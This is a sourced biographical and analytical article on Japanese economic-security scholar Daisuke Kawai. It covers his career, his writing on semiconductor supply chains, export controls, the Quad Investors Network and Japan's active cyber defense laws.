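# Daisuke Kawai: career and writing on Japanese economic security, semiconductors and AI

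## Kawai's career and the field he works in

Daisuke Kawai (川井大介) is a project assistant professor at RCAST, the University of Tokyo's Research Center for Advanced Science and Technology. He directs its Economic Security and Policy Innovation Program (ESPI). He works on economic security, which is how a country protects itself from harm done through trade, supply chains, investment or technology. He also holds an outside fellowship at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its profile of him, *Daisuke Kawai*, lists a special interest in critical and emerging technologies, a term governments use for technologies they treat as important to security, such as AI, advanced chips and quantum computing.

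Most public information about Kawai's career comes from short profiles of this sort on the websites of organizations that have given him a title. The subject usually drafts or at least approves such a profile, so it is good evidence of which posts he holds but weaker evidence of how much he has done in them.

### Economic security and the 2022 Act

Japan's version of the idea came from the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed the country for most of the postwar period. As Suzuki recounts in *Economic Security in the Free Trade Regime*, the party set two aims in its recommendations of December 2020 and May 2021. The first, strategic autonomy, means not depending too heavily on other countries for essential goods and technology, so that a foreign export ban does not stop a key industry. The second, strategic indispensability, means making things that other countries cannot do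 without, so that they hurt themselves by cutting Japan off. Suzuki thought the recommendations "somewhat abstract".

Legislation followed quickly. An expert panel in the Cabinet Secretariat started work on November 26, 2021 and delivered its recommendations on February 1, 2022, according to Osawa's *Economic Security Challenges and Cyber Security*. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research wrote in *How Will the Economic Security Law Change Japan’s Sci-Tech Policy?* (2023) that the act's purpose was to minimize Japan's vulnerability to economic coercion.

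The Act has four parts:

- Supply chains: the government names critical goods, such as semiconductors and antibiotics, and helps companies secure them.
- Core infrastructure: it screens equipment that operators in fields such as electricity and telecommunications plan to install.
- Advanced technology: it funds research jointly with companies and universities.
- Secret patents: it can stop the publication of sensitive applications. A University of Tokyo commentary gives the reason, which is that researchers do not actively watch for foreign governments taking up their technology for military use.

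The government also created a ministerial office for economic security in 2021 and a dedicated bureau in the trade ministry in 2024, according to Kyoto Review's *Japan’s Economic Security Strategy*. The LDP has a headquarters for promoting economic security, whose chief secretary, Keitaro Ohno, spoke on a Brookings (2026) panel in May 2026.

Japan's economic security policy is narrower than the American one. *The shift from economic security to geoeconomics*, an article from the Institute of Geoeconomics, calls it strictly defensive, whereas the United States also counts offensive measures against other countries as economic security. The article also stresses how much effort the Japanese government puts into talking to business, since policies such as diversifying suppliers add costs and may be inefficient. Japan therefore has a steady demand for people who can move between ministries, companies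 and foreign think tanks, and Kawai's career has followed that pattern.

### Education and early posts

The fullest account of Kawai's background is at the end of *2024年度 日アジア太平洋フォーラム レポート*, a report he wrote for the Japan Economic Foundation after a forum in Manila in November 2024. Unlike the profiles in English, it covers his education. He has a master's degree with top honors from the Department of War Studies at King's College London and another from the Yenching Academy, a graduate college of Peking University. The account lists no first degree or doctorate and gives no dates for the master's degrees.

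Kawai has worked at several foreign-policy and security institutions, apparently all before he joined RCAST at the University of Tokyo, where he was working by February 2024. None of these earlier posts is dated. At the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), a foreign-policy think tank in Tokyo, he was a research fellow working on the Indo-Pacific. He held the same title at the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies, a public-policy graduate school. He also worked at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the British defense think tank, though CNAS does not specify his role. He served in the Japanese secretariat of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, an unofficial forum in which scholars and officials discuss regional security. This may have been part of his JIIA job, since JIIA hosts the council's Japanese branch.

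He also took part in several programs that bring early-career people into the security field. Kawai lists a fellowship in the Research Institute for Peace and Security's Japan-US partnership program, and selection as a young leader for two large defense conferences, the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore and the Munich Security Conference. In 2024 the Trilateral Commission, a private forum for political and business figures from North America, Europe and Asia, chose him as a David Rockefeller Fellow, and he represents the fellows from the Asia-Pacific.

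His one listed prize is from an essay contest that JIIA held in 2019 for its sixtieth anniversary. CNAS gives the title of his entry as "Building a Free and Rules-Based International Order". He won the *yūshūshō* (優秀賞), an award for excellence that ranks just below the top prize in many Japanese contests. No profile summarizes the essay's argument, and it is hard to infer from the title because Japanese diplomats were using nearly the same words in most of their speeches at the time.

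### The claim about the 2022 Act

According to his CNAS profile, Kawai's work "has contributed to the development of" the Economic Security Promotion Act. The Japanese government and the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the Cabinet Office's council on science policy, commissioned the work.

Commissioned work is research that an official body orders from an outside scholar or institute. It differs from a government post or a seat on the expert panel, and Kawai's profiles list neither. CNAS does not give a date for the work, the title of a report or the name of the institute that held the contract. The panel finished on February 1, 2022, so any research that shaped its recommendations must have reached officials by about then. The involvement of a science council suggests that the work more likely concerned the parts of the Act on advanced technology or patents than those on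 supply chains, but that is a guess.

The long profile attached to Kawai's Manila report does not mention this. The claim may well be right, since Japanese government bodies commission a lot of policy research. It could equally describe a study that officials relied on or one chapter in a volume that few of them opened.

### The Tokyo programs

The earliest dated record of Kawai at RCAST is the program for *Standardization of AI Safety*, a symposium held by the Economic Security Research Program (ESRP) on February 7, 2024. It lists him as project assistant professor and deputy director of ESRP. In Japanese universities, "project" (特任) generally marks a fixed-term appointment tied to particular funding, and assistant professor (助教) is a junior faculty rank. "Director" and "deputy director" describe his role in a program, not his seniority in the university.

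Two people ranked above Kawai in the Economic Security Research Program. Akira Igata, a project lecturer, was its director. Its chair was Katsuya Tamai, a professor who came to RCAST from administrative and intellectual property law, according to the program's *Katsuya Tamai*.

In its public work, the program mainly brought foreign officials and analysts to Tokyo. In October 2024 it held a symposium on AI and semiconductors with the Pacific Forum, a Honolulu think tank, with speakers from the United States, Australia, Singapore, India and the Philippines. The Economic Security Research Program's *CONVERGE*, a short notice of the event that does not name Kawai, sums up the talks in the words "promote", "protect" and "partnership". It also records a Southeast Asian plea to Washington and Beijing, "Don't Make Us Choose", and a hope that Japan could act as a "lynchpin" among countries with different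 technology priorities. Kawai took up a similar theme in Manila the following month.

He was still deputy director when he wrote the Manila report. Later profiles from CNAS and in RUSI's *Daisuke Kawai* list him as director of ESPI, so he became director after the forum on November 28, 2024. Igata now heads a third unit at RCAST, the Economic Security Intelligence Laboratory (ESIL), according to Pacific Forum's *Akira Igata*.

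How the three fit together has to be inferred, because ESIL's pages do not explain it. The Economic Security Intelligence Lab's *About us* describes work one would expect of ESRP, on supply chains, the governance of advanced technology, and symposiums with embassies and think tanks. It also lists as the lab's own several student events from 2024, including two from January and February, when Igata was running ESRP. The staff lists also suggest a connection. The Economic Security Research Program's *Experts affiliated with the ESRP* lists Kawai, Victor Ferguson and Megumi Avigail Yoshitomi. Ferguson and Yoshitomi also appear in the Economic Security Intelligence Lab's *Experts*, but Kawai does not. One exchange student's entry there still carries the ESRP name.

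ESRP's people and activities most likely continued under Igata's lab while Kawai moved to a program of his own in the same research center. It is unclear from these pages whether ESPI split off from ESRP or started separately. CNAS and RUSI name ESPI and its director but give no information about its staff, funding or output.

### Posts outside the university

Kawai's outside appointments multiplied at about the same time. The table sets the profile in his Manila report against the later ones.

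| Organization | Late 2024, per Kawai | Later, per CNAS and RUSI |
|---|---|---|
| Center for International Private Enterprise | Asia fellow | Senior fellow |
| Quad Investors Network | Policy adviser | Senior adviser and managing director for Japan |
| Keio University, SFC Research Institute | Senior researcher | Senior researcher |
| Kaetsu University | Part-time lecturer and visiting researcher | Not listed |
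| Center for a New American Security | Not listed | Adjunct senior fellow |
| National Bureau of Asian Research | Not listed | Nonresident fellow |
| Keizai Doyukai | Not listed | Special adviser to the chairman |
| Suntory Holdings | Not listed | Special adviser |

Kawai's American posts are affiliations with policy organizations. CNAS works on defense and foreign policy, and he belongs to its Indo-Pacific program. The National Bureau of Asian Research studies Asia for American policymakers and companies. The Center for International Private Enterprise, an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, promotes private business and market reform abroad. People with "adjunct" or "nonresident" titles usually keep their main job elsewhere and occasionally write an article, give a briefing or join a panel. His title at the Quad Investors Network, which aims to bring private investment to critical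 technologies in Australia, India, Japan and the United States, is more operational.

Kawai's newer posts in Japan are in business. He advises Keizai Doyukai, an association of corporate executives that publishes policy proposals, and Suntory, a drinks company with large operations abroad. What he advises them on is not public. Neither post appears in an earlier RUSI profile, also titled *Daisuke Kawai*, from his time as deputy director.

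CNAS goes further, saying he gives strategic counsel to senior leaders in Japan's government, bureaucracy and companies, "influencing critical decisions". It gives no example of such a decision, so the sentence is best read as promotion. His business posts do matter for reading his policy work, though. In economic security policy, governments ask companies to bear costs for the sake of the state, and Kawai advises people at such companies while directing a university program on what the state should do. That may give him a better idea of what firms will tolerate, but it also gives him business ties that readers should know about.

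No source found supports Kawai's reported tie to the Berkeley APEC Study Center at the University of California, and his CNAS, RUSI and Japan Economic Foundation profiles list no Berkeley post. IGCC's *Vinod Aggarwal* lists Aggarwal as the center's director.

### What he has written

His traceable publications are policy writing rather than journal articles. They include the prize essay, a paper for the Australian National University, the Manila report and a chapter for the Pacific Forum in November 2025. He has probably written others, since RUSI also lists him as a guest contributor.

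The Australian paper came out with the university's National Security College while Kawai was deputy director of ESRP. According to an ESRP notice, "New opportunity for Indo-Pacific digital trade" argues that the Quad countries (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) have an opening to write rules for digital trade, among themselves and across the region, by adopting a principle called Data Free Flow with Trust. Under this principle, which Japan launched in 2019, data should cross borders freely so long as each country can rely on the others to protect privacy, security and intellectual property. The obvious difficulty is that India declined to sign the declaration that opened talks on the idea at that year's G20 summit in Osaka. Quad rules on data would require India to change its position, or would have to be loose enough for India to accept.

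The Manila report is more revealing because Kawai separates what the participants said from what he thought. The forum, which the Japan Economic Foundation ran with the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, had sessions on American economic policy after the 2024 election, regional trade agreements, and climate and energy.

Participants described how the United States was using laws such as the CHIPS and Science Act to cut its dependence on China by moving production home or to friendly countries. Kawai was wary of this shift, which he thought might produce a "selective globalization" (選別的なグローバル化) premised on security. If separation from China continued, he thought, world trade could break into blocs, and it would be hard to keep the region's two big trade agreements effective. These are the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China, and the Comprehensive and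 Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, which does not. He advised Japan to stay aligned with the United States while spreading its supply chains across a wide range of Asia-Pacific countries. He also worried that governments would give labor and environmental standards lower priority as they concentrated on geopolitical risk, and he wanted Japan to lead in writing shared rules on them.

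Kawai also argued that trade agreements with a security motive can harden blocs, and that countries that find it difficult to join the large agreements may end up in a lower tier and resent it. He wrote that Japan should take care that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) does not come to see it as leaning too far toward the Quad and the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, an American-led economic grouping. If Japan did not address that suspicion, he wrote, it could lose trust in Asia over the medium to long term. Kawai was a policy adviser to the Quad Investors Network at the time, so he had a stake in the Quad's success.

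In the climate session, he returned to supply chains. Clean energy needs rare metals and rare earths that come from a few places, and he saw a scramble for them as the gap between rich and poor countries widened. He supported Japan's policy of helping Southeast Asian countries cut emissions while treating coal power with emission controls as a reasonable option. He thought Japanese companies had useful technology to offer, but that pressing it on countries without regard to local needs would cause friction.

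Kawai thought Japan and Southeast Asia ranked their priorities differently because their circumstances differed, not because their values clashed. Some Southeast Asian governments seek investment from both the United States and China and balance among several powers. He considered this approach more realistic and flexible in many respects than Japan's diplomacy, and wanted Japan to learn from it.

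This is a short report by a guest of the organizers, and its proposals are general. Its main gap is that it advises Japan to keep in step with Washington and to diversify widely, but does not say how to choose when the two conflict. For example, the United States might ask Japan to stop selling chipmaking equipment to a country that Japan wanted in its supply chains. The report also does not say who would pay for the diversification. Southeast Asian flexibility is an awkward model for Japan, because Japan is a treaty ally of the United States and most of the governments he admires are not.

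## His case for protecting technology while cooperating with allies

The Manila report left open what Japan should do when staying close to Washington conflicts with spreading its supply chains widely. Kawai's longest available text, the chapter "Forging a Resilient Tech Ecosystem", covers this tension in more detail. It was published in November 2025 in a Pacific Forum volume by Manantan, Govella and colleagues (2025). He argues that Japan cannot simply break away from China because it depends on China for things it cannot easily get elsewhere. In his view, keeping advanced technology from China helps but does not make Japan independent. He concludes that Japan should restrict a few technologies tightly and work with friendly countries on standards, research funding and export rules.

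The chapter grew out of CONVERGE, the Pacific Forum's October 2024 symposium at RCAST. The US State Department funded the symposium, a "Track 1.5" dialogue in which officials and outside experts talk informally. The organizers invited Singapore and the Philippines as test cases for cooperation between Southeast Asia and the Quad. The program lists Kawai on a panel about security threats to AI and chips. In a brochure, the Pacific Forum (2024) promised a "playbook" on helping technology, talent and investment move around the region.

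Kawai seems to have written parts of the chapter in 2024, since he describes the 2022 Economic Security Promotion Act as two years old, but he also cites sources from 2025. He often writes about what "Tokyo" or "Japan" recognizes or envisages, which makes it hard to tell government policy from his own advice. In May 2025 he discussed similar subjects with Michael Beeman, a former American trade official, in *U.S.-Japan Technology and Economic Security*, an episode of the podcast Asia Insight.

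### Autonomy and indispensability

Kawai wants Japan to achieve both of the LDP's aims, strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability. In the chip industry, Japan is closer to the second than the first. Japanese companies' own technology for logic chips, the kind that do the computing, stalled at 40 nanometers, a level the industry reached well over a decade ago (smaller numbers mean newer processes). Japan lacks autonomy in anything finer because its companies need foreign technology or foreign factories to make it. But Akabane (2026), in *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*, also reports that Japanese companies have over 30 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment and about half of the market for materials. This gives Japan strategic indispensability, because foreign chipmakers would struggle without these suppliers.

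Akabane calls autonomy defensive and indispensability offensive. A policy can easily serve one without helping the other. Kawai mostly writes about them as a pair, which causes some of the weaknesses in his argument.

### How exposed Japan is

Kawai writes that China dominates roughly 220 strategic sectors and Japan only 15. He took these figures from *European Economic Security*, a study for the European Parliament by Chimits, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), but they count products, not sectors. The study treats only seven sectors as strategic, among them chemicals, health and electronics. Within those sectors, China has more than half of world exports for roughly 220 products. By the same measure, the European Union has 94 products, the United States 28 and Japan 15, so Japan's total looks less alarming when compared with the American one.

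The count also measures how much the world relies on each country as a seller, which is closer to indispensability than to exposure. Chimits and colleagues measure exposure separately. They call a country dependent on foreign supply for a product if it buys from few countries, few countries export the product, and it imports more of it than it exports. Japan is dependent for 538 products, 168 of them in strategic sectors, and China supplies 55 percent of Japan's imports of the 538. China is dependent for only 205 products. These figures would have supported Kawai's argument better.

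He also says that China has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for refining rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The article he cites, *What China's Ban on Rare Earths Processing Technology Exports Means*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that China processes nearly 90 percent of them, which is a measure of output, not capacity. The Atlantic Council's *Mapping China's strategy for rare earths dominance* (2025) gives 90 percent for capacity, which supports his wording.

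The figure does not show how badly a cutoff would hurt Japan. In 2010 China informally stopped rare-earth exports to Japan after a maritime dispute. Since then, according to Armstrong and Urata's *Economic Security and the Revival of Industrial Policy in Japan* (2026), Japanese companies and a public corporation have built up stockpiles, in some cases enough for three years. A government-backed partnership with an Australian producer supplies about a third of Japan's heavy rare earths. China can still cause serious disruption. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that Chinese exports have resumed after more recent restrictions but fluctuate from month to month, and that some countries get licenses more reliably than others. Stockpiles protect well against that kind of disruption but poorly against a permanent one.

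### Why Japan cannot simply leave

Kawai considers complete disengagement from China impractical because China controls too many chokepoints. He also thinks a retreat is under way, helped by the 2022 Act. As evidence, he says Japanese direct investment in China has fallen roughly 60 percent from its 2017 peak, a figure he attributes to the Bank of Japan without citing a publication.

Even if that is right, companies can stop building factories in China and still buy from existing ones. Armstrong and Urata report that China's share of Japan's total trade peaked at 23.9 percent in 2020 and was still about a fifth in 2023, and that China supplies 99 percent of Japan's laptops and tablets. Japan has therefore reduced its dependence only a little, which supports Kawai's view that leaving is hard. The figures give less support to the idea that the Act has achieved much, though 2023 is early to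 judge a law passed in 2022.

Armstrong and Urata go further and question whether Japan should want to retreat. They argue that deep involvement in shared supply chains makes coercion more harmful to the country doing it, and that a richer, more open Japan can better absorb a shock. Kawai partly agrees, since he wants to keep free trade and treats prosperity and security as complementary.

He differs from them mainly on China. He thinks that Beijing has given up on genuine market liberalization because it wants the central place in the world economy, and that it forces foreign companies to hand over technology. If he is right, more trade will do little to restrain Beijing. The 2010 embargo fits his view, since China and Japan already traded heavily, but it is only one case, and nobody can count the embargoes that trade prevented.

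### What export controls can do

Kawai then argues that restricting technology cannot by itself give Japan autonomy. He points out that Chinese companies have obtained restricted American chips through third countries, although those channels are narrowing, and that older chips still work well for many tasks.

Kawai could make this point more strongly. Export controls limit what China can buy from Japan, but Japan's autonomy depends on what it has to buy from others. A control may preserve a Japanese lead in chipmaking equipment, for example, but it will not supply a mineral or an advanced processor that Japan lacks.

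Controls can also damage the lead they are meant to protect. Industry representatives at CONVERGE said that reactive, "knee-jerk" rules might do more harm than good, because they could be costly and disrupt innovation for several years. Manantan and colleagues give no figures for this objection and, under the meeting's confidentiality rule, do not name who raised it. Companies that sell to China have an interest in raising such objections. Still, some participants wanted more analysis of Chinese retaliation, which by then included controls on graphite, gallium and germanium.

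In his chapter, Kawai says restrictions must be well justified so that they do not impede legitimate business, and he wants close consultation with companies because they hold most of the relevant data. These steps would help prevent hasty rules, but even carefully designed controls reduce sales, and he does not say who should bear the loss.

### A small yard with a high fence

Kawai says Japan emulates the American policy of a "small yard and high fence", which means strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. He thinks the Japanese version is less politicized. Japan's economy is so entangled with China's that restricting trade for show would do Japan too much damage.

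Some evidence supports this. In March 2023 Japan added 23 categories of chipmaking equipment to its export-control list without naming China as the target. Armstrong and Urata also find that Japan justifies the vast majority of its trade-distorting industrial policies by resilience or competitiveness, while the United States cites national security and geopolitics much more often. These are the reasons governments give, and they may have others.

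However, Japan adopted the 2023 controls after talks with the United States and the Netherlands, so it did not arrive at them by economic reasoning alone. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, it also tightened controls on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Kawai does not discuss this case, which Armstrong and Urata cite as a departure from multilateral norms. It seems among the most politicized uses of export controls, and the target was another American ally. Japan's entanglement with China may make it careful toward China, but that does not protect a smaller partner.

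He also gives no test for which technologies belong in the yard. The CONVERGE participants agreed that the Indo-Pacific has no accepted list of critical technologies. Japan's lists keep growing. The 2022 Act led to support for 20 critical technologies, and in November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced investment in 17 "strategic fields", which range from AI to shipbuilding. These lists cover what to subsidize, not what to restrict, but they suggest that governments find it easier to call an industry strategic than to leave it off.

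### The danger of a rich countries' club

Kawai also worries about protecting technology too strictly. If advanced countries form an exclusive bloc, he argues, prices will rise and developing countries will turn to cheaper Chinese suppliers, as they have for 5G networks. He therefore wants Japan and its partners to offer technology that poorer countries can afford.

Kristi Govella of Oxford makes a similar case elsewhere in the volume by Manantan and colleagues. Chinese equipment appeals to Southeast Asian buyers because it works and is affordable. She wants the Quad governments to bring down the cost of Open RAN, which lets mobile network operators mix equipment from different makers.

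Neither author estimates the cost, and Kawai does not say who would pay it. One example in the same volume suggests the cost could be large. Ben Scott, who was at the Australian National University, writes that Australia granted the telecommunications company Telstra US$1.33 billion in 2022 so that it could outbid a Chinese competitor for Digicel, a mobile provider in Papua New Guinea. Scott calls such solutions "whack-a-mole" and unsustainable.

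### Two chip projects as a test

Kawai thinks competition drives innovation and that massive subsidies, which he associates with China, often hamper it. This view is hard to reconcile with Japan's own policy. Armstrong and Urata put Japan's government funding for semiconductors at 3.9 trillion yen in the three years to April 2024. That was about 0.71 percent of GDP, a larger share than the American program's. Kawai mentions that Tokyo directly supports large companies, but he does not apply his criticism to Japan. He also does not name the two biggest projects, although both would test his approach well because they depend on foreign partners.

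| | TSMC Kumamoto | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign partner | TSMC of Taiwan, majority owner | IBM, which licenses the technology |
| Chips | 12–28 nanometers | 2 nanometers |
| Main users | Japanese makers of cars, machinery and electronics | Probably American technology companies |
| Subsidies, per Akabane | 476 billion yen for the first plant, 732 billion for the second | 1.722 trillion yen, 2022–2025 |
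| Status | In production since late 2024 | Production planned for fiscal 2027 |

Akabane expects the Kumamoto plant to largely achieve its purpose. It buys equipment and materials from Japanese suppliers, and Japanese manufacturers need its chips. Critics reply that some essential steps, including packaging the finished chips, still happen in Taiwan, so a crisis there could still stop supply. The plant probably adds to Japan's autonomy, but it adds little to Japan's indispensability because the manufacturing technology belongs to TSMC.

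Rapidus is a state-backed startup in Hokkaido that wants to catch up with the world's most advanced chipmakers. Akabane argues that even if Rapidus succeeds, it will do little for Japan's own supply chain. Japan has almost no industry that uses 2-nanometer chips, and the lithography machines needed to make them come only from ASML, a Dutch company. Rapidus would put Japan in the middle of a chain that starts in the Netherlands and ends in the United States. That could make Japan useful to its allies, but calling it "indispensable" would be an exaggeration while TSMC and Samsung are ahead of Rapidus.

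The recent news is mixed at best. James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, reports that in July 2026 the company had a prototype and 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, describes reported trouble with the fast memory cells that processors need. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, relays a December 3 Nikkei Asia report that the company has delayed its chips for AI data centers to fiscal 2028 or later. It still plans to start making simpler chips, for uses such as cars and robots, between October 2027 and March 2028.

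The delay may hurt Rapidus more than it hurts Japan's supply security. Most customers want the AI chips, but Akabane thinks Japanese demand is most likely to come from self-driving cars.

Armstrong and Urata are more worried about what happens if Rapidus fails. Japan's central government debt exceeds 200 percent of GDP, and a government that has called a company a national priority will find it hard to stop funding it. Kawai's chapter does not answer this concern. He wants friendly countries to share the burden by pooling resources, but at Rapidus, IBM contributes the technology and Japanese taxpayers carry much of the risk.

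### The Quad Investors Network

Kawai's main idea for pooling money is the Quad Investors Network (QUIN), a nonprofit initiative that brings together investors, entrepreneurs, technologists and public institutions. He thinks Japan wastes a lot of its talent. Its civilian science policy has started from promising research, while its defense research has started from military needs, and the two have been difficult to merge. Companies avoid risk, and some are reluctant to work on technology with both civilian and military uses. Funding is fragmented, and few programs help startups across borders.

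He wants QUIN to give early-stage technologies steady funding and to connect research institutes, companies and policymakers in the four countries. He writes that it "must evolve into a truly concrete platform", implying that it was not one yet. He does not say how much money it needs, where that would come from or who would choose the investments. He also does not say what should happen if a jointly funded company develops something that one of the four governments wants to restrict. The only source he cites on QUIN is its own website, and he gives no example of a technology it has helped.

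Govella also recommends building on QUIN by including Southeast Asian partners. But she points to an obstacle in AI, where Australia, India and Japan each have strong research and investment links with the United States and much weaker ones with each other. A better-funded QUIN might strengthen those weaker links, or it might just add to the ones with the United States.

Kawai recommends a larger role for an organization he advises, but the contributor note in the volume by Manantan and colleagues lists only his university posts. The connection does not make the proposal wrong, but it makes the missing details harder to excuse, because he was better placed than most authors to supply them.

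### Rules for export controls

Finally, Kawai wants transparent international rules on when a government may restrict exports. He overstates the case when he says the World Trade Organization (WTO) cannot arbitrate matters of national security. WTO rules allow members to take otherwise prohibited measures for security reasons, but Chimits and colleagues note that a WTO panel rejected the broad reading of "security" that the United States had used to justify tariffs on steel and aluminum. The bigger problem is enforcement, because the WTO's appeals body no longer functions.

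In its place, Kawai looks to smaller groups: the G7, the Quad and the two big Asia-Pacific trade agreements. He admits it is unclear how they would handle critical technologies, and hopes that Japan's rules, if they work, will become a model for global ones. Armstrong and Urata, who are much more skeptical of Japan's policy than he is, recommend a similar approach for subsidies, starting with the two trade agreements and bringing the results to the WTO later.

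One problem with the groups on Kawai's list, however, is that none includes both the United States and China, the two countries whose export controls matter most to Japan. The United States belongs to the G7 and the Quad but to neither trade agreement, while China belongs only to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership.

Rules among allies would still be worth having, partly because allies apply pressure too. In July 2025 Japan agreed to facilitate up to $550 billion of investment in the United States, in a deal that gave it lower car tariffs than Washington had threatened. Kawai's chapter, published four months later, treats economic coercion almost entirely as a problem posed by China. If Japan took strategic autonomy literally, it would also have to ask how much it can safely depend on the United States.

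## How he treats the security of AI and semiconductors

Export controls protect a technology only while it stays secret. If hackers copy the drawings for a chipmaking machine, a competitor can try to build one instead of applying for a license to buy it. Kawai discusses this danger in the second half of his chapter in the volume by Manantan and colleagues. He argues that Japan's chip and AI companies hold designs worth stealing, and that an attack on one supplier can spread through a supply chain. So he thinks strong defenses in Japan are not enough while partner countries enforce their security standards unevenly.

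### Theft and disruption

Kawai's main example of a thief is APT41, a hacking group widely linked to the Chinese state, which has allegedly targeted product designs and trade secrets. He also worries about employees, who may steal files on purpose or let an attacker in by mistake. He writes that Japan has responded with stricter vetting, regular training and tighter limits on access, but that these measures can fail "if one link of the chain is compromised".

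Attackers can also do damage without stealing anything. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. A stoppage at a Japanese maker of chip equipment or materials could hold up factories abroad. Strategic indispensability adds to this risk, because the harder a supplier is to replace, the more an attacker gains by shutting it down.

Kawai describes no actual attack on a Japanese chip company and gives no estimate of losses. He says Toshiba builds cybersecurity into its supply chain, but two of his other examples of good corporate practice, Toyota's closer ties with parts makers and Sony's expansion in South and Southeast Asia, are mainly ways to avoid shortages. Sony's expansion may make cybersecurity harder, since each new site or supplier gives attackers another place to break in. Kawai wants Japan to have both more varied suppliers and tighter security, but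 he does not discuss how these goals might conflict.

### A subcontractor with weak controls

Suppose a Japanese company makes precision valves for chipmaking machines and pays a foreign subcontractor to produce some parts. The company trains its staff and limits who can open its design files. But it has to send drawings to the subcontractor, whose employees log in with only a password. An attacker emails one of them a fake invoice, gets the password and copies the drawings. The attacker hasn't touched the Japanese company's own computers, and the company may not learn of the theft for months.

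If the subcontractor can log in to the Japanese company's ordering system, an attacker who has taken over the subcontractor's account could log in too. The attacker could also use ransomware on the subcontractor, which would stop the parts from arriving and delay the valves and eventually the machines.

Kawai's first remedy is for companies to audit their suppliers and monitor them continuously. An audit would probably catch the password problem, but would be less likely to catch it at the subcontractor's own suppliers, which the Japanese company may have no right to inspect. Continuous monitoring requires even more access, which a subcontractor that also works for the company's competitors has good reason to refuse.

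He also wants mandatory disclosure of incidents. If the subcontractor had to report the break-in quickly, the Japanese company could close the shared account and warn its customers. This would limit what the attacker could do next, though it would not get the drawings back.

Shared baseline standards could prevent the break-in, for example by requiring a second login step. Kawai points out that countries already have common frameworks, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework from the United States and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, but that enforcement differs by country. If so, another standard will achieve little unless somebody checks that companies follow it. He includes regular audits in his baseline, but does not say who would carry them out across borders or what would happen to a company that failed one.

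Last, he proposes regional "Centers of Excellence" to train cybersecurity specialists and spread good practice. These would help the subcontractor only slowly, though they might do the most for countries with too few specialists to enforce any standard. He does not suggest the centers' location or size.

Kawai says Japanese officials are careful about sharing important data with countries whose defenses are weaker. That caution makes sense for chip designs but less so for warnings about attacks, which are most useful to the companies with the weakest defenses and can usually leave out the designs. His chapter treats the two kinds of sharing together.

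### The burden on smaller companies and ASEAN

Kawai gives no figures for the cost of these measures. Much of the work of preparing for an audit is the same for a company of 50 people as for one of 500, so strict rules would be a greater burden on the smaller company. Common rules might also save the smaller company money, since a subcontractor with six foreign customers could prepare for one inspection instead of six. Which effect is larger depends on how demanding the rules are and whether customers accept each other's audits.

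The same problem arises between countries. The cost of meeting security requirements could help create the rich countries' club that Kawai fears, though he does not apply that worry to his own proposals. If a Southeast Asian parts maker cannot afford to meet the requirements, Japan may lose that supplier to China.

A modest security baseline would reduce this risk. In his chapter on Australia in the volume by Manantan and colleagues, Ben Scott says Australia's training programs in the region concentrate on basic precautions, which matter however sophisticated the attacker is. Australia's list of eight such precautions includes installing updates, keeping backups and requiring more than a password to log in. These are much cheaper than continuous monitoring, and a second login step would have blocked the simplest version of the attack on the subcontractor.

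Scott also warns that Australian companies, after at first sharing more information about cyber threats with the government, began to share less because they feared officials would use it to regulate or penalize them. The government responded by proposing limits on how it could use the information and no-fault terms for companies that report ransomware. A small subcontractor that expects to lose its contract after reporting a break-in has an even stronger reason to keep quiet, and a government promise of no penalty would not remove that reason. Kawai's proposal would also need to give subcontractors some protection from their customers.

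Governments are moving toward binding rules. At a conference in March 2026, officials from the European Union, Japan and Australia said that voluntary frameworks had run their course, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EU, Japan, Australia Move From Voluntary Cyber Guidelines to Binding Law* (2026). Japan's new cybersecurity strategy includes requirements for small and medium-sized companies.

### Active cyber defense

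Kawai's chapter is out of date on active cyber defense, which means government action to disrupt an attack before it does damage. He writes that LDP lawmakers are "striving to implement" it, but the Diet had passed the necessary laws in May 2025, before the chapter came out. He was right that the system was not yet working.

The idea comes from Japan's 2022 National Security Strategy. 内閣官房国家サイバー統括室's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), an explainer from the government's cybersecurity office, quotes the strategy's three elements. This is where each stood in early December 2026:

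| Element | Status |
|---|---|
| Companies report attacks, and the government shares information and helps them respond | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| The government uses data from telecommunications companies to find servers that attackers may be using | Due in November 2027 |
| Police and the Self-Defense Forces break into attackers' servers and disable them | In force since October 1, 2026 |

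Japan can already disable a hostile server, but it will not have one of the main tools for finding such servers for another year. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) puts the gap between the reporting duty and the new detection powers at roughly 13 months.

The delayed part, which is also the most contentious, will let the government monitor communications within Japan, between Japan and other countries, and between foreign countries by way of Japan, even in peacetime. Critics fear that this will violate the constitutional guarantee of the secrecy of communications, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026). An independent commission, set up in April 2026, oversees the system. A senior government figure told テレ朝NEWS that the power to enter servers was the cyber equivalent of being able to strike enemy bases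 (*「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置*, 2026). Kawai's chapter does not discuss the constitutional question.

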